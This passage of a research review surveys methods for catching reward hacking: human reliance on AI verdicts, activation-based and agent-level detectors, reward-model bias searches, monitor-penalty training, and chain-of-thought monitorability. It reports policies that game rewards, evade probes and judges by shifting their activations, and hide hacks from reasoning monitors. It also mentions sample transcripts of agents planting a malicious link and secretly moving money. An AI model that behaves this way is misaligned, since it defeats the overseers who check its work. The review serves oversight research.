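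The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3%. Using the majority vote on these sentences and the assistant's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people on the 280 sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant, and eight saw different parts of its output. The tenth saw a "debate" between two full outputs that supported opposite verdicts. The table shows five of the groups.

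| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Assistant's verdict was right | Assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

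The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears three times elsewhere and fits the breakdown.

The selected quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The full list of search results didn't help by itself, so the selection seems to have mattered. An assistant can also find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the evidence may still reach the right conclusion.

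Adding reasoning and verdicts produced clear over-reliance. Raters were about 15 percentage points more accurate than unassisted raters when the assistant was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the assistant is right, the net effect in percentage points is roughly

$$14.7\,p - 16.5\,(1-p).$$

At the observed 60.5%, the gain is 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in this study. If the two effects stay the same size, showing the reasoning and verdicts would do more harm than good below about 53%.

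Raters over-relied on the assistant even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead them, so a warning label is not enough to prevent over-reliance. When the assistant was wrong, showing raters a verdict with a confidence level also reduced their accuracy. Accuracy was also lower with a verdict alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The debate avoided over-reliance, but this may be because raters ignored its long text.

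Raters still over-relied on the assistant's reasoning and verdicts in a separate test where they could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. Unassisted raters did become more accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1%, up from about 61%). The quotations improved accuracy, but every form of assistance increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and raters took longest when they saw only the search results.

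The p-value for the overall benefit of quotations was 0.023, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group. If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. In a larger follow-up, overall accuracy was 91.3% with majority votes by raters who had quotations, up from 89.3% with unassisted votes. But the unassisted votes came from the first round, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some later raters' extra practice may have contributed to the gain.

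The final round drew on the same pool of raters, and practice had a large effect. Their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was now 74.1%, and showing them quotations no longer improved it significantly. Showing quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Assistance that helps new raters may therefore hinder experienced ones, so a developer should test it on the people who will use it and repeat the test as those people improve.

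### Showing candidate answers

Jain also took part in a study of more varied tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,886 questions cover specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. In one condition, GPT-5-mini gave participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

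The main comparison used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Seeing the model's candidates raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong.

Participants adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But people did no worse on average with help than without it, even when the model was wrong. This is weaker evidence of harm than the drop Jain and colleagues found.

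The averages hide some questions on which assistance did harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, neither candidate was right, and most unassisted people answered correctly while most assisted people did not. Some of these questions were tedious, such as long logical expressions, and a ready-made answer may have tempted participants to skip the work. The candidates helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long story.

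Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered these, referred those it was unsure about to people for help, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked fairly well for factual questions that required several separate searches, but not for detecting deception. Of the 122 questions, 17 were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. This method got none of them right, while the majority answer among unassisted people was right on nine.

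In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. A reward model that scores every part of an output could likewise miss a problem that lies in the purpose the parts serve together.

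Deception also makes it harder to decide which cases people should review. The confidence of Jain and colleagues' assistant was a good guide to its accuracy, so they could send people the sentences it was unsure about. On the 306 deception transcripts in the later study, GPT-5-mini's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, but did not test this.

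### Experts who judge before seeing the AI's score

Reviewers may be less likely to defer to a model if they form their own opinion first. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the AI judge's score and rationale for each rating, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own rating.

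The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to make them wrong. The analysis covers 26 of these errors. Participants knew the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

The experts agreed less with planted errors than with accurate scores, averaging 2.73 versus 3.85 out of 5. A randomly chosen planted error would have a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen accurate score about 77% of the time. This is an AUC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

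If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the accurate scores. They caught 51% of the errors that made a video look too good and 40% of those that made it look too bad. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still missed 45% of the errors of four points, the maximum on this scale.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings next to planted errors and 17% of those next to accurate scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without revising their ratings. But someone who spots a wrong AI score has no reason to change a rating made independently, so keeping it may be the right response. Only 17% of the revisions next to planted errors moved toward the planted score, which would be about 11 of 312 ratings. This result is much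 more encouraging than the 44% catch rate.

On the outputs the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores and rationales. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. The reference scores were also set by a researcher who had read the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' original ratings, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The experts agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores, but this could happen whenever a group sees the same score, even a wrong one.

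A specific rationale can still be valuable. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A reviewer could check this objection in a textbook, but a low accuracy score alone would be much harder to check.

### Why fact-checking is not the detection of reward hacking

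CriticGPT and the translation highlights marked suspected faults in an output. The most successful assistance in the Google DeepMind study instead quoted web pages, and the researchers had already chosen the sentence each rater should check. That study is therefore good evidence about how to help someone verify a claim, but little evidence about whether marks help people find a problem in a long response. The experiments with candidate answers and EduPanel's rationales mainly tested how people respond to a model's opinion. None of these experiments showed reviewers which words had affected a reward model's score.

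Fact-checking also differs from looking for reward hacking, which requires judging whether an output earned its score for the right reason rather than whether its statements are true. In the earlier example about boiling water, a reviewer with good evidence could correct the false sentence and still not realize that the references had produced the high score. When Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to answer every problem with one introductory sentence, its answers contained no factual claim to check.

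Training also makes over-reliance more dangerous. The assistant in the Google DeepMind study was right on 60.5% of the difficult sentences, and nobody had selected those sentences to fool it. A policy that learns to exploit a reward model produces more of the outputs that the model overrates, so the model could be wrong about most of the outputs it scores highest. If it were right about only 20% of them, the earlier formula would predict a loss of about 10 percentage points from showing reviewers its reasoning and verdicts. A high score is itself a kind of verdict, so the direction is worrying even though the number would surely differ for another task.

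Withholding the score until a reviewer has made a judgment might reduce the risk of over-reliance. This would work well with an evidence lock, which requires a judge to finalize its quotations before scoring. People could also over-rely on reports from automated hack detectors, which search outputs for exploits.

A direct experiment would mix outputs from a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model with honest outputs that have equally high scores. One group of reviewers would see marks on the passages that raise the score most, a second would see the same number of marks placed at random, and a third would see no marks. Reviewers would try to identify the outputs that exploit the reward model and explain how they do it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the marks' locations helped, and the honest outputs would show how often marks led people to suspect an exploit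 that wasn't there.

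## Finding reward hacking in responses and training runs

Automated detectors can check far more outputs than people can. Several detectors from 2026 also mark the tokens, actions or training steps where reward hacking seems to occur, so they offer some evidence about whether localizing judgments helps. Most examine the policy instead of the reward model, so their marks suggest where the policy is hacking the reward but don't necessarily explain why the output scored well.

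### Token marks from a policy's activations

A detector can score each token a language model writes, while the model is still writing, by using its activations, the patterns of activity inside the network. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built such a detector for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on ordinary instructions and once on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game their grading criteria. They trained classifiers to tell which version an activation came from. The detector averages the classifiers' probabilities over a response and reports a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

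The researchers tested the detector on further versions of the models, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and used GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the reference. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The paper doesn't report precision (the share of flagged responses that were hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flagged) separately, so a developer can't tell whether to expect more false alarms or more missed hacks.

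Wilhelm and colleagues labeled every activation by the version of the model that produced it, so an honest sentence counted as hacking if the hacking version wrote it. A high token score therefore means that the token resembles the hacking version's writing, not necessarily that it belongs to an exploit. Scores were highest early in the Llama model's reasoning and late in the Qwen model's, but the researchers had no marked exploits to compare them with.

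In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) labeled tokens. Their method, Representational Effective Theory (RET), compresses a model's activations into a short list of numbers and learns how this list changes from one token to the next. They applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, which wrote programs for competition problems. Flaws in the testing software let some programs earn the reward without solving the problem.

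The researchers trained the detector before the model had learned to hack. A different language model wrote synthetic solutions. Some used an exploit, some considered one and rejected it, and some never mentioned one. Labels marked the passages that adopted, developed or implemented an exploit. The researchers ran this text through the original GPT-OSS-20B and trained RET to predict the labels from the model's activations. Reinforcement learning then produced a version of the model that hacked often, and they applied the unchanged detector to 553 of its responses.

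A randomly chosen hacking token scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary token 99.5% of the time. Precision could still be low, because if there are many ordinary tokens, wrongly marking even a small share of them can produce more false marks than correct ones. The paper plots token precision against recall and describes precision as high at settings where RET finds most of the labeled tokens.

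RET flagged a response when at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It caught every response labeled as a hack and raised 14 false alarms. But the rules used to label responses checked only the final answer, and the language model that helped label tokens had found exploit-related reasoning in ten of the 14. In one of these, the policy chose an exploit but stopped before writing any code. A reviewer shown only the alarm and an answer without an exploit would probably dismiss the alarm, but could recognize a near miss if also shown the marked passage.

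Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested whether the activations that RET flags contribute to hacking. As the model wrote, they adjusted its internal state at tokens scoring above 0.5 to lower the score. On 64 problems, the share of responses that hacked fell from 37.5% to zero, and the model still solved all twelve problems it had solved honestly before. Adjusting in the opposite direction increased hacking. These results are better evidence that the activations contribute to hacking than accurate flagging alone, although more of the adjusted responses ended without an answer.

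The test of token marks was easier than real use would be. It left out passages that consider an exploit without adopting it, which a reviewer could easily confuse with passages that adopt one. The researchers also knew the exploits in advance and trained the detector on text about them. Finally, the policy's output included explicit reasoning about cheating, which the detector could mark, but a policy that has learned to flatter its judge may never write such reasoning.

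### Marks on an agent's actions

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to detect hacks by AI agents that type commands into a computer, using records from the Terminal-Wrench dataset. They then deleted one action at a time from the records and measured how much the network's score changed. In records of hacks, about 54% of the total change came from the first fifth of the actions, which suggests that a reviewer should start at the beginning.

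The hacks themselves may not have been concentrated there. The agents in the hacking records had been told to hack, and Terminal-Wrench used a language model to rewrite their messages without references to those instructions. The descriptions of the honest records mention no such rewriting, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize rewritten text. Xu and Gao's judges had a similar problem when they relied on signs of how errors had been planted in a benchmark.

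The results without the agents' messages fit this suspicion. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest records, the detector caught 83% of hacks with the messages and 8.5% when the researchers removed them. A second detector, trained without messages, caught 23%. The drop doesn't prove that rewriting was the cause, because agents' reasoning can also reveal their intentions. Either way, the actions that moved the detector's score may not be the hack itself.

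The second detector's marks were easier to interpret. They often fell on commands that inspected the files used to check the agent's work. The hacks it missed were mostly ordinary file browsing, which looked the same as honest work.

### Hacks that appear only in aggregate

Some reward hacking looks harmless in every individual response. Suppose a judge gives extra credit to medical answers that end with good wishes. A reviewer who reads one such answer has no reason to object, and if the judge pointed to the last sentence, the reviewer would see only a kind remark. But suppose 10 out of 100 sampled answers ended that way early in training, and 70 out of 100 do now. If the true rate were still 10%, a sample of 100 would usually contain between 4 and 16 such answers, so 70 would be almost impossible by chance.

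An answer that is long, flattering or restates the question can be the right response to some prompts. The evidence of a hack is that one of these features spreads to prompts where it doesn't help, while scores rise. A detector that judges one response at a time can't detect this pattern, however accurately it marks each response.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a way to study such hacks when the cause is known. Their environment, CHERRL, uses a judge that scores responses against a list of criteria and adds a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

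$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main experiments). The features were particular words, phrases of good wishes, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers record both parts. They can therefore tell when the bonus, rather than better answers, starts to drive the score.

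They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset. Six of eight training runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy developed hacking, three on general instructions and three on medical questions. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

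### Finding when hacking began

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the onset without knowing about the bonus. The detectors had the prompts, responses, grading criteria and total scores from each step. The researchers' own detector is an AI agent that compares early responses with late ones, guesses which feature has changed, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread. Two fixed monitors judged responses one at a time, one with the scores and one without.

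The table compares the agent with the general coding agent that had the smallest total error and with the fixed monitor without scores. The ranges show how far the onset moved across the 12 pairs of thresholds.

| Rewarded feature and task | Onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| Particular words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
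| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The detection agent's errors add up to 120 steps, compared with 198 for the coding agent. Four of its six answers fell within the range and the other two missed by five or six steps, though it wasn't the closest in every run. Both fixed monitors missed all three medical runs. Their detections in other runs may also overstate their performance, since an alarm at step 332 in a run where hacking began at step 478 looks more like a false alarm than an early warning.

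Having the scores did not help the second fixed monitor, which suggests that comparing responses over time mattered more. The agent's report also includes examples and an explanation, so it can direct a developer to the relevant part of the training run and help them decide which saved version of the policy to return to.

The six-run comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise an alarm in a healthy run. Each run also had only one added bias, which produces a cleaner pattern than the many overlapping biases of an ordinary judge.

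The policy exploited good wishes and particular words within about 120 steps, but took more than 450 to exploit self-praise. Early in training, self-praise was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while good wishes and the particular words were about as common in both. A policy may therefore first exploit the features that look most natural in a good answer, which would make these hacks harder for reviewers to spot.

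### Searching scored answers for biases

A developer can look for patterns before training a policy at all. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model sets of responses with their scores and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove each suggested feature $A$ while changing little else. The feature's bias strength is the average difference in score between the two versions,

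$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big].$$

A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred responses with it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred responses without it. The search kept the most promising features, asked a model for variations, and tested those too. It needed only scores from the reward model, not pointers, rationales or access to the network.

The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a standard leaderboard at the time. It covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, ten of which passed a final test on new data. The strangest was that the model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. The search found this by accident, because one of the sampled responses had a typing error. The model gave lower scores to responses with typing errors, but the search moved on to doubled words, then extra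 spacing, then triple spaces.

A pointer would have been little help in finding this bias. None of the original responses had triple spaces, so there was nothing to mark, and in a response that did have them, the cause would be spread over the whole text. The search also found a more worrying bias, which was that the model rewarded quotations attributed to officials without a citation. To follow up, the researchers had models add plausible invented details to answers about fictitious events. The additions raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, while Claude preferred the version with the invented details only about 16% of the time.

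Some of the ten biases are debatable. One is a preference for suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory distresses the user, which many people would consider good advice. The search also depends on which biases the language model proposes.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a search across many answers with something closer to pointing at specific passages. Its explainer is a language model that compares two responses and describes behaviors that may have earned one of them the higher score. Another model tests each description by quoting the passages that show the behavior, then removing the behavior from the higher-scoring response and adding it to the lower-scoring one. If the description is faithful, these edits should lower the first score and raise the second. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer descriptions that passed both tests.

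After this training, 38% to 48% of descriptions passed both, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's descriptions. An explanation that a developer reads is therefore more likely to fail the test than to pass it. The rewriting may have caused some of the failures.

Imperfect explanations can still be useful when many are combined. He and colleagues filtered the descriptions from 50 pairs scored by one reward model and grouped them into six suspicious preferences, including padding, polished wording and restating the user's situation. They then added these features to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses below the better ones. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered biases account for only 2.5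 points of the gain. For the other two reward models, the advantages over ordinary data were 3.1 and 0.4 points.

Neither study shows whether the quoted passages improved the search. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found biases in a different reward model without using quoted passages, and no experiment tested both methods on the same model.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A developer with a good detector will be tempted to use it in training, either by penalizing flagged responses or by removing them from the training data (screening). The policy then gets more reward when the detector finds nothing, and one way to achieve that is to keep hacking in ways the detector misses.

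In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested detectors of reward hacking on a 4-billion-parameter policy, with ten training runs for each setup. Their main environment was programming problems with a flaw that let the policy replace the tests. They also built a medical chat that partly rewarded agreeing with a mistaken patient, and a biography-writing task that rewarded detail enough to encourage the policy to make things up. The detectors were either probes (small classifiers that use the policy's activations) or language models acting as judges.

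When flagged programs were simply penalized, the policy in most runs still learned to hack, in ways that the detectors classified as clean. When the detector was a probe, the policy first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and later its activations also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. Training against one judge also made the policy harder for other judges to catch. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

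A detector's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to its value. To see why, the researchers simulated detectors that were correct except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. These did as well as real detectors or better, even when they were less accurate, because the policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

The reward for this environment makes it possible to work out how accurate such a detector has to be. A program that passes the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag costs 3. If the detector is right with probability $a$ and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

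$$\text{hacking: } 3.5 - 3a, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a).$$

An honest attempt earns more than hacking on average when the detector's accuracy $a$ exceeds $1 - p/2$, where $p$ is the fraction of problems the policy solves. The policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking usually took hold, so the detector would need to be right more than 82.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, hacking earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. If the policy solved 20% of problems, the two would earn the same at 90% accuracy. This helps explain why easier problems might reduce hacking. In the experiments, they did so even without a detector, and the policy hacked in 60% of runs on the easy problems and 100% of runs on the hard ones.

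Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also increased the policy's incentive to change how it appeared to the detector. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into producing almost only wrong answers. When the detector was a probe, screening stopped the shift in activations, though some runs still hacked by exploiting mistakes the probe already made. Screening gave no benefit when the detector was a judge.

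Wong and colleagues then combined what had worked: more sensitive thresholds, easier problems, stronger judges, and using probes to screen rather than penalize. In the medical chat, the improved designs reduced hacking to the rate of a policy trained without the flawed reward. In the biography task, an improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of hacks in its training data but about 30% of those the policy later produced.

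*Steering RL Training*, a smaller benchmark that used the same flaw in programming tests, had a more encouraging result. Penalizing responses flagged by a probe kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The difference may be that this probe was trained on hacked and honest solutions to the same kind of problem. Wong and colleagues first used probes trained on other datasets, and when they trained one on hacks from their own environment, it also suppressed hacking. In new runs, however, the policy's activations still shifted to lower that probe's score, so a low rate of hacking doesn't guarantee that the detector still works.

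### Penalizing only the marked tokens

Inaccurate penalties can also make a policy worse at its real task. *Steering RL Training* suggests that this happens partly because a penalty applies to the whole response, so legitimate code is penalized too. It proposes penalizing individual tokens as a next step. *BALTO* had shown that precise penalties can help with unsupported claims, but reward hacking is a harder test because the policy has more to gain from avoiding detection.

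Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried token penalties with RET. Flagged tokens lost reward, and heavily flagged responses also lost their reward for passing the tests. In three runs, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps, twice as long as the training that had produced the hacking model. The resulting policies also solved more new problems honestly than the untrained model or policies trained without a detector.

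This doesn't show that location was responsible, because a simpler probe used in the same way did about as well, and the main comparison had no version that penalized whole responses for the same alarms. How the researchers applied the penalty did matter. When they trained the policy directly to lower RET's scores, known examples of hacking no longer triggered the original alarm by step 720. When they used the scores only to adjust the reward, RET still flagged nearly all of them.

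### Hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention

A policy can also become hard to monitor when no detector affects its reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favored exceeding it. A monitor then read each model's written reasoning, without the final output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal.

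The models learned to hack in 59% to 100% of their outputs, but the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, while the outputs could be three times too long. Counting the words reveals this hack, but a monitor required to point to evidence in the reasoning would find no incriminating passage to mark.

Another task is especially relevant to reward models because the policy was itself a judge. It divided a score between two answers that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. The reward favored Gemini. The trained judges followed this preference in at least 93% of cases but rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. The monitor scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines catching hacks with avoiding false alarms. A stronger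 monitor didn't help, because the judges' reasoning seldom contained the information it needed.

As the first step of their remedy, Yan and Hewitt gave a language model outputs with different rewards from across a training run and asked what the reward seemed to favor. It wrote several descriptions, and the researchers kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward. In the judging task, the language model correctly wrote in one description that the reward favored Gemini's response regardless of quality. The researchers then repeated the training with the chosen description in the prompt for half of the outputs, while teaching the model being trained to reason the same way without it.

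After this, the monitor flagged 85% of hacks. The models still hacked in 79% of outputs, down from 87%, so the method mostly made hacking visible rather than preventing it. It also caused more false alarms about judges trained on the correct reward. The description may be the most valuable part for a developer, because it states the flaw in one sentence, which could be enough to fix the reward without training the policy to confess.

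### The missing comparison

None of the studies cited here compares how well people detect reward hacking with and without a reward model's own pointers. The activation-based detectors mark the policy's behavior, and CHERRL's agent works from responses and total scores. *RewardExplainer* tries to explain a reward model's scores, but it tests the explanations by editing responses and using language models as judges. The closest study with people is an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model that secretly exploited the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of that model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* for testing other auditing methods, which could include pointers.

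The experiment at the end of the previous section would compare marks on the passages that raise the score most with random marks and no marks. It would test whether pointers help people find hacks in single responses, but it would miss hacks that appear only in aggregate. To cover those, reviewers would need samples from whole training runs, some with hacking and some without, and the same amount of time for each run. They would say whether the policy was hacking, name the feature it was exploiting, and estimate when this began. One additional group would get a summary of the marks, such as a chart of the phrases marked most often at each stage of training. Another would get no pointers but a list of suspected biases from an automated search. If the list helped as much as the marks, there would be less reason to require pointers for this purpose.

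CHERRL would be a good source of runs because the researchers choose the feature that earns the bonus. When that feature is good wishes, self-praise or particular words, they could mark exactly the text responsible, which would give reviewers nearly perfect pointers. If these pointers didn't help reviewers, less faithful ones probably wouldn't either. If they did help, the researchers could repeat the test with pointers from an ordinary reward model to see how much of the benefit remains.

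The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers correctly identify 60% of runs without pointers and 75% with them, the researchers would need about 150 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would need more if each reviewer judged several runs, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

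## What a requirement could demand and what it would cost

Developers and regulators may have to choose among at least three kinds of rule before anyone runs these experiments. A format rule would require a reward model to output a pointer with its scores. A performance rule would require the pointers to pass stated tests. An access rule would require the developer to let auditors run their own tests on the reward model, whether or not it produces pointers. A developer could comply with any of these without making reward hacking easier to find, so whoever sets the rule also needs a way to check whether the rule works.

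### Who sets the rule and which scores it covers

A laboratory could adopt any of these rules for its own training runs. Its engineers already have the reward model, the policy's outputs and the scores, and they want to find exploits because exploits ruin training runs. But the laboratory sets its own deadlines, and it may relax the rule when a release is late. An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a problem but sees only what its contract allows. A regulator can compel the laboratory to cooperate, but it has to write rules that still make sense when training methods change.

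Requiring a pointer for every score makes sense when the pointer determines the reward, as the token marks in *BALTO* do. For human review it is excessive, because nobody will read most of the pointers. If 1% of a policy's outputs contain a hack, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one; at 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The reviewer still has to recognize the hack, and needs samples from several stages of training to see a feature spread. Sampling the highest-scoring outputs would probably find more hacks, since hacks earn high scores.

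A rule could also cover only high-stakes uses, such as training medical assistants or grading students. This is easy to apply when a judge is used for one task, but much harder when a single reward model scores medical answers, poems and code to train the same general-purpose model.

### Requiring a pointer

A format rule is the easiest to write and check, and one published tool, Petri, already produces roughly what such a rule would require. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox for auditing language models, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which the company develops with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. An auditor model invents a user and talks with the model under test for up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript from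 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy. It writes a justification for each score that cites specific messages, and the viewer links the justification to those messages.

The links are useful because a full audit produces at least 6,460 scores, from more than 170 scenarios and 38 dimensions. A reviewer who doubts a high sycophancy score can open the cited message and see whether the model flattered the user. This works even if the judge chose the score for some other reason, because the message is direct evidence of how the audited model behaved, which is what the reviewer wants to know.

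A citation is less useful to someone looking for reward hacking if the cited passage did not affect the score. Petri's judge also has an easier job than a reward model, because the audited model is not normally being trained to raise the judge's scores.

A developer could comply with a format rule by marking the whole response every time or by always marking the opening sentence. Less obviously, the developer could have a second model mark something plausible after the reward model has produced its score. A judge can also drift into empty compliance during training, even if the developer doesn't intend it. One judge began repeating the same criticism because doing so increased the reward for its reasons.

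An auditor can catch the crudest unfaithful pointers by measuring how much of each response they cover and how often they fall in the same place. Pointers that look plausible but don't reflect what determined the score can pass both checks. To catch those, the auditor has to change the marked passages and see how the score changes. A performance rule would require this test from the start.

### Requiring pointers to pass tests

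A rule could require an auditor to draw 400 scored responses and rescore two copies of each, one without the passage the reward model marked as the basis for its score and one without a random unmarked passage of the same length. The model would pass if deleting the marked passage changed the score more in at least 80% of cases. With 400 responses, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish good markings from poor ones.

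An audit that reports only overall accuracy could still miss the failures that matter most. If 1% of the responses contain hacks, pointers that are right for 90% of ordinary responses and none of the hacked ones would score about 89% and pass easily. The auditor should therefore report separate results for responses that contain known exploits. One way to do this is to train a copy of the reward model with a hidden bonus, as the CHERRL environment does, and check whether the pointers reveal it. A bonus that researchers add on purpose may be easier to find than a bias the model learned from its data, so passing this test would be encouraging but would not prove that the pointers catch learned biases.

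Developers can also train for the test. A reward model could learn to react strongly whenever someone deletes the passage it marked, while continuing to reward a bias that runs through the whole response. Xu and Gao's trained judges show this risk, since they located planted errors almost perfectly by relying on where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Secret tests that change each year would make training for the test harder, especially if they combine deletions with rewrites and irrelevant labels.

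None of these tests involves a human reviewer. The best evidence that a performance rule helps oversight would be that reviewers find more exploits with the approved pointers than with the same number of random marks.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations computed after a decision can't fulfill transparency duties when the party supplying them has interests opposed to the recipient's. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as an engineer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to an applicant who may contest it. The bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can challenge, and Bordt and colleagues argue that it can get one without lying, by choosing among many plausible explanations.

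Their experiments, which use tables of personal or medical data, show how wide the choice of explanations is. They applied four standard explanation methods to a single prediction by one model. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 features, while another attributed the largest share to the ninth. For each person in a credit dataset, they found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if these facts had been different".

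Changing the model is another option. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations for the same prediction could differ. More worryingly, on a cancer dataset, Shapley values for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

They also argue that checking the explanations doesn't solve the problem. To learn whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to query the model. But an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and use their own tests to check the model for whatever problem the law is meant to address.

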